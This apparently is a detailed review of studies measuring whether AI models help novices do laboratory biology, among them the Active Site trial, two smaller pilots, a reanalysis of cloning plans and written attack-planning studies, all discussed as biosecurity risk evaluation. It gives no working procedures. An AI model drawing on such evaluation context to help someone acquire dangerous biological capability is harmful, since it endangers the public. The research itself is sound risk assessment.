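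The evidence from education has a different weakness, which is that students have teachers and use laboratories where the equipment works and somebody has already tested the exercise. Advance's *Practical Laboratory Skills*, a one-day course at Harwell in England, accepts people who are new to laboratories and covers the use of common equipment, measuring liquids and preparing solutions. The course supports Jia and colleagues' claim that a beginner can learn the basics quickly, but its students have a tutor who can correct their grip or spot a badly set instrument before they know anything is wrong.

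Jia and colleagues allow for this by giving separate times for supervised and unsupervised learners. At the most basic level, supervised learners take days and unsupervised learners take weeks, which gives a rough estimate of how much a teacher helps. A teacher may help more at later levels. The estimates draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial that timed beginners. Experienced people may be poor judges of this, because if learners often absorb a skill without they or their teachers noticing, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says, experts will tend to forget how much help they had. Home experimenters are better evidence than graduates because many had no formal teacher, but those who gave up seldom publish an account of it.

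Learning a technique is also easier than performing it reliably many times in a row. Suppose a procedure has twenty routine steps and a beginner does each one correctly 95% of the time. If any slip ruined the work, the beginner would finish about 36% of the time, while someone with 99% reliability would finish about 82% of the time, even though both could pass a test of any single step. This favours the view that practice matters. Jia and colleagues would reply that many procedures tolerate errors, which would make the difference much smaller.

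The two sides agree more than they appear to. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and the Soviet plant spent three years adapting one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument doesn't depend on measuring liquids being difficult. They disagree mainly about which skills a harmful outcome requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the decisive ones are unconscious personal skill, a team's shared knowledge and the ability to fit many stages together. Jia and colleagues regard expert judgement as the real barrier for a novice but think an attacker may not need it. Brent and McKelvey think a model can put most of the decisive knowledge into words.

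If people can learn basic techniques in a few weeks from public videos and manuals, the control group in a trial can learn them too, and AI can add little at that step except speed. AI could add more where advice is scarce, such as working out why a procedure failed. As in the O-ring model, that help would also be more useful to someone who already had the basic skills. So if Jia and colleagues are right, we should expect less uplift from teaching simple techniques and more from good troubleshooting.

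### Evidence that would separate the two views

SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes the share of a scientist's expertise that is truly tacit as an important empirical question. A trial could address it by giving beginners the same harmless laboratory task and different kinds of help. One group would have manuals and videos, another would also have AI, a third could exchange messages with a human expert, and a fourth would have that expert at the bench. If messages from the expert worked nearly as well as the expert's presence, most of the missing knowledge could be put into words. If only the group with the expert at the bench improved, Olvera's account of hands-on mentorship would look much stronger.

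Comparing AI with the distant expert would also help show whether the model's advice was the obstacle. If the expert's messages helped and the model's didn't, the problem would be the quality of the model's advice, and a better model might fix it. Existing results suggest that researchers should distinguish poor advice from the difficulty of acquiring tacit skill. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices succeeded at cell culture more often than expected, and Rodriguez and colleagues later found that the models in that trial had often given wrong advice.

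Such a trial would also have to last long enough for people to learn. A beginner who fails on the first day may succeed in the fourth week, as Jia and colleagues predict for basic techniques. Recording each person's progress every week would test this prediction. If most unsupervised beginners still couldn't perform these techniques reliably after two or three months, the prediction would be too optimistic.

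None of this would test communal knowledge, which a person working alone doesn't have. To test that, researchers would need to compare individuals, newly formed teams and teams whose members had worked together before on a longer project with several stages. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the established teams would do best even with the same documents and similar individual skill. If one person with AI did as well as an established team, that would be strong evidence against her view for projects of that size.

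The premise about the simplest route to misuse is harder to check, because trials have to use harmless substitutes and publishing a detailed argument about which skills attackers could do without might help them. Specialists with access to confidential assessments can examine the question privately, but outsiders then have to take their conclusion largely on trust.

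## What happened when novices used AI in a real laboratory?

The largest public test of whether AI makes beginners better at laboratory work ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 novices and gave about half of them access to the leading AI models of the time. Those with AI were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than those with only the internet, though they tended to get further before they stopped. Two smaller pilots, one by Los Alamos National Laboratory and one by Anthropic, also put beginners in a laboratory.

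### How the Active Site trial worked

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. On a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, 84% scored ten or less. But they scored above average on a test of nonverbal reasoning, with both groups averaging about 115 compared with the usual 100.

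An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The trial offered 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, or 156 hours in total. The control group could use search engines, videos, scientific papers and textbooks, and read online forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Four people in the control group later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they excluded these four.

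The AI group had the same internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two that were released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment. They also had safety training, but no training in laboratory methods. For each task, they were given a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant. They had to find a method, choose the materials and learn to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but they were not allowed to study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help.

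The first of the five tasks, a warm-up, was to measure tiny volumes of liquid. The next three formed the "core sequence", which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In these, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a harmless virus that laboratories use as a research tool. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

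Two coordinators collected both groups' samples and mixed them together, so the staff who tested them didn't know who had used AI. On the second day, when few people were passing the warm-up, Hong and colleagues introduced an easier standard for moving on. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff could produce with the same supplies. They made that cut before learning which results belonged to which group, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either group.

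### How many people succeeded

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%).

| Task | Control group | AI group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
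| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about 76% of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people finish the core sequence. It also isn't good evidence that AI had no effect, because only nine people finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. The confidence interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling.

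Those nine finishers are also an example of the problem with multiplying average success rates. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so everyone who produced the virus had completed two core tasks. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, we'd expect about two people in each group to have completed everything, but four did in one group and five in the other. The same people probably tended to do well at both tasks, whether because of ability, persistence or hours worked.

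The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded, and the P value fell to 0.025.

The second comparison shouldn't count as separate confirmation, because it uses mostly the same people. It leaves out 12 people from the control group and 13 from the AI group, of whom only two from each group had succeeded at cell culture. Removing them raised both success rates and widened the gap slightly. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task measures a different skill. If the four tests were unrelated and there were no real effects, the chance of at least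 one significant result would be nearly one in five.

AI probably helped people with cell culture, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The timing of the successes makes the effect more believable. Half the AI group had succeeded by day 31, while the control group took until day 45 to reach half. Averaged over everyone, including people who never succeeded, the AI group was about six days faster. Successful members of the AI group also typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control group.

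A difference of one standard deviation in participants' nonverbal reasoning scores predicted success at cell culture about as strongly as access to AI did. Previous biology experience didn't predict success, perhaps because the trial had excluded anyone with much of it. Hong and colleagues also looked for kinds of participants whom AI helped more than others and found none, but a trial of this size could easily miss such differences.

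Surprisingly, more than half of the beginners in the control group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or AI. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn these skills from a mentor. The result fits Jia and colleagues' view that unsupervised beginners can learn basic techniques in weeks, although the control group took more than six weeks to reach a 50% success rate.

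Some of the AI group's lead in virus production may have carried over from cell culture, because more of its members qualified to attempt the task. Among people who had succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 (26%) in the AI group produced the virus, against 9 of 42 (21%) in the control group. That is a ratio of about 1.2, compared with 1.54 in the table.

### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. It also assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are likely to be similar, so the estimate for a task with few successes is partly based on results from the others. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind is 1.42, meaning that people with AI would succeed about 1.4 times as often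 as people without it. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, while the observed ratio was 0.79. The observed ratio is based on only nine finishers, whereas the model uses 765 results, one for each participant on each task. Under the model, the control group's lead on the full sequence was mostly due to chance, because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks.

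This seems a reasonable way to interpret sparse data, but it assumes that the tasks have something in common. If AI is good at explaining cell culture and bad at choosing pieces of DNA, success at the first does little to predict success at the second. Hong and colleagues also ran this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis. They tried several versions of the model and got broadly similar pooled estimates.

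They conclude that the average uplift on such a task was probably modest and unlikely to exceed 2.6-fold. That limit applies to one typical task, and gains can multiply over a longer project. Three independent tasks with a ratio of 1.42 each would give an overall ratio of about 2.9. The limit is also specific to the models and users in the trial, and a later model could exceed it.

### More progress but no more finishers

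Whether people completed a task doesn't show how far they got, so Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. Each task's steps ran from starting it to meeting the standard for success. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step except the final one in molecular cloning.

Active Site reports in its summary of the trial that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. It doesn't list the 17, but they are probably the steps of the core tasks, which have five, seven and five steps in the paper. The paper's other five steps belong to the RNA task. The summary's count and the paper's have the same exception, so they appear to describe the same result.

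Both counts overstate the evidence, because the steps aren't independent. Nobody reaches the fourth step of a task without passing the first three, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps even if AI gives no further help. The 22 comparisons are closer to four independent ones, one for each task. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far people progressed in each task, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81% to 96%. That's fairly consistent evidence of a benefit, but much weaker than 21 wins out of 22 would suggest.

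The count also depends on where the steps fall. Before the trial, the researchers registered one milestone for each task, fairly late in the procedure. In virus production, ten people in each group reached it, so the AI group had no lead there. Some steps were also scored leniently. Rodriguez and colleagues found that of the 56 people in the AI group credited with requesting the right materials for cloning, only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked.

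In the cloning task, participants had to make two DNA constructs. The milestone was to get one of them at least nearly right, which 22 people in the AI group and 18 in the control group did. Full success required both constructs to be free of errors, apart from some harmless kinds, and 12 people in the AI group achieved it, compared with 14 in the control group. In the RNA task, twice as many people reached the milestone with AI (14 against 7), but the gap was smaller for full success (8 against 5).

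This can happen when AI helps mainly with the early steps. Hong and colleagues describe barriers that stop beginners from doing any meaningful work, such as having to find an approach and identify the materials it needs. A chatbot can shorten that search, but it may be less useful when a nearly correct result has to become an exact one.

AI can also change who reaches the later steps. Suppose that without AI, 20 out of 100 people get halfway and 15 of them finish. With AI, another ten get halfway, but they are weaker than the first 20 and none of them can do the second half, so the number of finishers stays at 15. Someone looking only at people who got halfway would see the finishing rate fall from 75% to 50% and might wrongly conclude that AI made people worse at the second half. The cloning results look like this, but with so few people, the difference at the last step could also be due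 to chance.

In cell culture, by contrast, most people who reached the milestone also finished (53 of 58 in the AI group and 42 of 49 in the control group). No difficult final step cancelled the AI group's early advantage, so it lasted to the end.

The deadline may have mattered too. Working faster helps people finish only if they would otherwise have run out of time. Participants could attempt the RNA task only from session 23, which left them little more than three weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who had reached the later steps might eventually have finished. That is plausible for those who needed only a few more attempts, but less likely for those who were repeating the same mistake. The completion figures alone don't indicate how many people were in each group.

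### What the trial left out

Participants worked in a laboratory that was already stocked and equipped. Hong and colleagues caution that the results don't show that a beginner could establish a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. The researchers had also simplified some tasks, especially cloning.

No participant joined the tasks into one workflow. For safety, the researchers designed the tasks so that they couldn't be combined into anything dangerous, and they supplied ready-made DNA for virus production. A participant who made a small error in cloning therefore didn't carry it into the next task. In a connected project, they would have had to notice the error and trace it back. "Completing the core sequence" in this trial means passing three separate tests, which is easier than completing the real chain of steps.

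The 5% to 7% of participants who passed the core tasks is therefore probably higher than the share who would succeed at a whole project from nothing. But the trial also lowered the success rate by limiting the help and time that people normally have. Outside the trial, a person could read in the evenings, ask a question on a forum, phone a friend who works in a laboratory or carry on for a year.

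The effect of the omissions on uplift is less clear, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps with the omitted work. AI might add a lot to planning and purchasing, which mostly depend on information, or it might add nothing if suppliers' checks stop the buyer. Good advice on tracing an error through a connected project is scarce, so AI could help more there than in the simplified tasks, but it could also lead a beginner further astray.

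### Two smaller pilots

Los Alamos ran its pilot with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes the pilot's single task, which lasted about three days. Participants had to put a piece of DNA into bacteria, get the bacteria to make a harmless protein and prepare a sample for testing. Five had only internet access, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Each participant could make two attempts.

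On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had done so. Tests then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the control group, so one person in each group had apparently done everything right without making the product. This is a good reason to test what people make as well as watch them work.

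The seemingly large difference on the first attempt is weak evidence that AI helped, because it comes from only ten people. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about one time in four. By the end, the groups differed by one person.

Experts also stepped in when participants were stuck, for example by helping someone write a better prompt, so that the researchers could observe later parts of the task. The completion rates therefore don't show what beginners could do without expert help. The Active Site trial, which allowed no such help, is a better test of that.

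The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly told them to press a red button that did not exist. Most found the spoken and visual help distracting and went back to text, although the researchers had expected beginners to prefer it. The text-only o1 seemed to avoid this error, but some people said that reading its long answers slowed the work.

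*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. The Active Site trial would have benefited from this, because people who failed at cell culture never got to try virus production, and so nobody knows whether AI would have helped them with it.

In 2024, Anthropic ran an even smaller pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of its model Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that both groups did surprisingly well, with no sign of uplift. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge may hold beginners back less than many people think, but acknowledged that the study was very small and the procedures fairly simple.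 The result therefore supports that view only for simple procedures.

Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also helped fund the Active Site trial. The forum and another funder each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Task difficulty explains much of the difference between the three studies. Anthropic's procedures were too easy to reveal uplift, and the Los Alamos task was fairly easy once experts were helping. Active Site's core sequence was so hard that few people in either group finished it. The evidence of uplift is clearest for Active Site's cell culture task, which was moderately difficult, with about half the control group succeeding. Active Site also notes that it could detect differences more easily on individual tasks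 than on the full sequence. The three studies don't show that AI helps only with moderately difficult work, because that is also where small and medium-sized trials can detect an effect.

### Newer models and more experienced users

As of early December 2026, no public hands-on trial has compared people with and without access to models released in 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still uses the Active Site results to discuss novices' laboratory work. Those results come from models that developers have since replaced several times. Rodriguez and colleagues expect more uplift from newer models because these models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

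Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in the UK AISI's internal hands-on studies. This doesn't by itself show uplift, because some novices in the Active Site trial succeeded at hard tasks without AI. The article also reports an almost fivefold increase in non-experts' chance of writing a workable procedure, which is different from carrying one out.

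Recent evaluations have often tested the AI without a human user. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra carries out as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it can on its own. Like other benchmarks, these tests don't measure how much further a beginner would get at the bench with the AI's help.

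There is also no public hands-on trial with experts. This is a serious omission if, as the O-ring model implies, good advice helps skilled people more than beginners. In METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's senior authors calls for researchers to start piloting such studies now. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and a trial of expert teams would need a different task, since they could probably complete the standard procedures without AI. If the task is to design something new, researchers have no established result to compare the design with. Work that could have dangerous uses would also need much stricter oversight.

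## Was hands-on skill what held the laboratory novices back?

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' notebooks and chat transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that many people who seemed to have failed at the bench had been working from a wrong plan. The trial had found at most a modest benefit from AI, and one obvious explanation is that a chatbot can't teach people to use their hands. Hong and colleagues also considered whether participants knew how to get good answers from the models and could tell when an answer was wrong.

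### Learning by watching

In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The AI group spent more time with AI than with any single website, but they still watched a lot of videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than a written conversation can.

The ratings are weak evidence that a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back, though. The control group had no AI to rate, so its answers show only that YouTube was rated above other websites. The AI group rated YouTube above each individual model, but people who found AI helpful may have split their votes between models, so YouTube might not have been rated above AI as a whole. Both groups could also watch the same videos. Good videos may explain why the control group did so well at cell culture, leaving AI less to add, but that wouldn't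 show that a lack of manual skill stopped people from finishing.

AI seems to have helped more with the most manual tasks, the reverse of what we would expect if manual skill had been the main obstacle and AI couldn't help with it. In the liquid-measuring warm-up, half the AI group had passed by about the second day and half the control group by about the third. Those who passed typically needed five attempts with AI and eight without. The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, which also depends on technique. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists help with "tasks involving tacit knowledge" among the signs that AI was useful. In molecular cloning, where participants had to do much of the planning on a computer, people with AI succeeded slightly less often than people without it.

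AI may have helped without directly teaching manual skill, by finding a clear procedure or explaining a failed attempt, which left novices more time to practice. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the models gave good advice and novices lacked the manual skill to use it.

### Getting good answers out of the models

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to give the best help it can. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have given a model more information than a beginner's description of it. The true share may be lower because the count excludes images sent to Anthropic's Claude models, which accounted for about a quarter of the group's AI use.

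Hong and colleagues checked whether heavier use predicted success, but only for cell culture. They found no clear relationship between success and either the amount of text per session or the number of images. They conclude that more use doesn't simply produce better results, and that participants may have needed more prompting skill than a four-hour course gave them.

The evidence is too imprecise to rule out a benefit from heavier use. For a one-standard-deviation increase in text per session, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 30% in the odds of success to nearly a tripling. People also chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, so the comparison could hide a real benefit from asking. Longer conversations also don't necessarily reflect more skilful use.

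How much prompting skill matters also depends on the model. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that the trial's models handled poor prompts much worse than models from 2026 did. A novice who left out an important detail in 2025 was therefore more likely to get a bad answer than one who did the same a year later. In METR's lessons from the trial, one of the trial's senior authors lists teaching novices to get good results from new models as an unsolved problem for future studies, though better models may solve part of it.

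### Advice that a beginner can't check

Experts usually write benchmark questions, and they know the technical terms and which details to include. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can also judge an AI's suggestions, discard the wrong ones and ask better questions. Novices may lack the knowledge to do any of this, which could explain why other studies have found AI useful to trained researchers while this trial found so little benefit.

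Some wrong advice is easy to catch. In the Los Alamos pilot, the volunteers could see that the red button did not exist. An error in a piece of DNA is harder to catch because it is not visible in the sample. Participants in the Active Site trial could send their finished constructs for sequencing and learn within a day that something had gone wrong. They then had to work out whether the cause was the plan or their own technique, and beginners have good reason to suspect their technique.

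Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's change to the limits of the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. But someone can learn that a chatbot is often wrong and still not know which of its answers to ignore.

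The transcripts suggest that the quality of AI advice varied between tasks. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. In the cloning task, a model had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, and it often got them wrong. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the control group but was no better at requesting the correct ones.

### The SecureBio and RAND recount

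Rodriguez and colleagues examined that choice in detail. Before doing any cloning at the bench, participants had to select the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a suitable method of joining them. They could do both by studying the sequences on a screen, which took no manual skill. The researchers picked this step partly because they expected AI to be good at it, and partly because the notebooks recorded what participants did.

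In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them got credit for requesting the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 made both constructs. It therefore looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but been unable to do it.

A request counted as correct if it included the right pieces, even if it also included several wrong ones, so a novice who made such a request could still have used the wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked up what each person had used in their last attempt before they gave up or the trial ended.

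| AI group in the cloning task | Original coding | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and the right method | Not counted | 29 |
| Made both constructs | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate once the plan was right | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan in their last attempt that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. The other 17 had a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that success at the hands-on stage could be "as high as 41%", about twice what the original coding implied, and that mistakes by the models may partly explain the trial's small effect.

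### How much the recount shows

The recount is good evidence that the original figures overstated how often people failed because of poor technique. It is weaker evidence about how well the other 31 would have done with a correct plan, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The 29 who got the plan right may have been more careful or more persistent than the rest, and the trial's results suggest that the same people tended to do well at different tasks. If none of the other 31 could have done the bench work, the success rate for all 60 with a correct plan would have been 20%. The 41% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 29 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 59%.

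Using each person's last attempt could also make the bench work look easier than it was. Suppose someone starts with the right plan, fails through poor technique, concludes that the plan was wrong and switches to a worse one. The recount puts that person among those with a wrong plan, even though poor technique caused the original failure. People who succeeded had no reason to switch. Using the last attempt also creates the opposite bias, because someone who found the right plan in the last week had little time to make it work. The notebooks could show how often each case occurred.

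Most people with a workable plan still failed, so correct advice was not enough. But some of the 17 failures may have had causes other than poor manual skill, since participants also had to interpret their sequencing results and get two constructs exactly right. Ten people in the AI group who missed the final standard had made at least one construct that was nearly or fully correct, so they had managed the hands-on procedure at least once. They may have needed more consistency or more time, which is a much smaller obstacle than being unable to do the work.

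A wrong choice in a notebook also doesn't prove that a model recommended it. The participant may have left out the sequences, misread a good answer or ignored it. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so they are a likely cause of many of the 31 wrong choices, though probably not all. These explanations overlap, because a participant who asks a vague question can get a bad answer and also be less able to recognize that it's bad.

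The recounted figures cover only the AI group, so they are limited evidence about uplift. Fourteen people in the control group completed the cloning task, but the recount doesn't include how many others had a workable plan. If the control group chose correctly about as often as the AI group, the models were no better than a search engine at this step. If it chose correctly more often, the models misled people. If it chose correctly less often, AI helped with the plan, but the AI group lost that advantage during the lab work. Both groups kept notebooks, so researchers could find out by coding the control group's notebooks in the same way.

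A recount of one cloning step doesn't explain the rest of the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately chose a step where they expected advice to matter and manual skill not to, so its error rate is a poor guide to the other tasks. Virus production was also difficult for both groups, and manual skill may have mattered more there. Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio had argued that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills quickly. One of them, Nelly Mak, also worked on the reanalysis, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the count, though it doesn't change what the participants wrote in their notebooks.

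### What newer models might change

Models from 2026 avoid several of the old mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues can reasonably expect greater uplift in a new trial. In the cloning task alone, 31 people had a specific problem that a newer model could have solved.

The trial's numbers give a rough idea of how much difference that might make. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed a correct plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group, and the risk ratio would be about 1.75 instead of 0.85. If the 31 extra people with a workable plan had succeeded only half as often as the original 29, the ratio would be about 1.3.

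Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so even if everyone had passed cloning, at most 14 could have completed all three core tasks, unless the time saved on cloning had helped them with the other tasks. That would still be 18% of the group, compared with the 5% who did complete all three. A newer model might also give better advice about virus production, which could make the gain larger.

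All of this assumes that beginners would ask newer models the right questions and act on the answers, which tests of the models' advice don't measure. Newer models also still make mistakes about laboratory work in general. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI agents records from real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on the laboratory's own decisions. These decisions were harder than writing a standard cloning plan, and a good scientist might sometimes disagree with the laboratory's choice.

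The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist might supply such a hint without thinking about it. A novice wouldn't know what hint to give, so the same model could be much more useful to the scientist.

A trial could test the prediction by randomly assigning novices to a 2025 model or a 2026 one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with this design in another field. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either an older or a newer Anthropic model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The result is little evidence about laboratory work, but the same method would work there and would show how much more the newer model's advice helped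 novices. Measuring uplift over internet access alone would still require a control group without AI.

### Telling bad advice from poor technique

Researchers who record only the last step a person visibly completed will tend to blame the next step for the failure. In the cloning task, the last visible step was requesting materials and the next was bench work, so a wrong decision between the two looked like a lack of manual skill. This misdiagnosis was easy to make because it fit what many people already believed about tacit knowledge.

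Recording the plan each person used would prevent much of this confusion, especially if an expert who didn't know the person's group checked the plan before the bench work began. Researchers could also give a correct plan to some participants chosen at random. Their success rate would show how hard the hands-on work was for ordinary beginners, without the selection problem that affects the 29. Finding out why the others went wrong would still require reading their conversations with the models, which METR says can run to hundreds of pages.

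The diagnosis affects where biosecurity specialists direct their efforts. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes Rodriguez and colleagues' view that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier for novices, the field should worry more about trained insiders and about AI agents that misuse commercial laboratories. If bad advice was much of what stopped the novices in 2025, some of the protection it provided may already be gone.

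## What do studies of written answers and attack plans measure?

Many of the wrong plans in the Active Site notebooks contained mistakes that an expert could have found just by reading them. Written-task studies look for such mistakes. Because participants only answer questions or write plans, researchers can ask about dangerous subjects that they could never include in a laboratory trial. These written studies have also found larger effects than the hands-on trials. In the most detailed written study, beginners with AI answered biology questions correctly about three and a half times as often as beginners with only the internet.

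### What a grade captures

A graded answer can show that someone knows a fact, can choose a suitable method or can work out from a description why an experiment failed. A graded plan can also show that they put the stages in a workable order and remembered what each one needs. Neither shows how well they would do the practical work, where people spill samples, wait for late deliveries and misread instruments.

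A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test means agreement with experts, because the correct answer to each question is one that a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* suggests that leading models outscore individual virologists because their training text contains so much of this shared opinion. A high score is still useful evidence, since virologists are usually right about their field, but the test doesn't check whether the recommended fix works.

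Models also quickly approach perfect scores on most multiple-choice tests, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* shows. At that point, a test no longer indicates whether the latest model is more dangerous. Anthropic added planning trials partly because it also wanted a comparison with the internet.

### Two early planning trials

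In 2024, two studies tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack, and neither found a significant effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had a language model. Expert ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly (P = 0.64). The study had only 15 teams, and the models were public ones from summer 2023 that sometimes refused to answer.

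OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models they tested are now more than three years old.

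### Eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used newer models and gave people much more time. "In silico" means all the work happens on a computer. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The control group could search the internet but not use AI, while the AI group could also use several leading 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

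The eight task sets varied widely:

- Three tested practical knowledge of virology, molecular biology and work with human pathogens.
- LAB-Bench tested research skills such as reading figures and interpreting DNA sequences.
- World Class Biology set longer research problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam asked very hard academic questions.
- The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark set coding problems, such as programming simulated laboratory equipment.
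- Long-Form Virology was a single design exercise in several parts.

Time limits ran from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for the design exercise. Participants recorded their best answer and their confidence every half hour.

Ten people without science backgrounds, including graduates in English, film and psychology, answered the questions in six of the sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds took the coding and design tasks, and most did only one task, either with or without AI.

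Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. It is larger than the risk ratio, which compares the accuracy rates themselves, unless success is rare in both groups. Estimated accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which gives a risk ratio of about 3.5. If accuracy without AI is 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with AI. The effect is large, but novices with AI still got most of these questions wrong.

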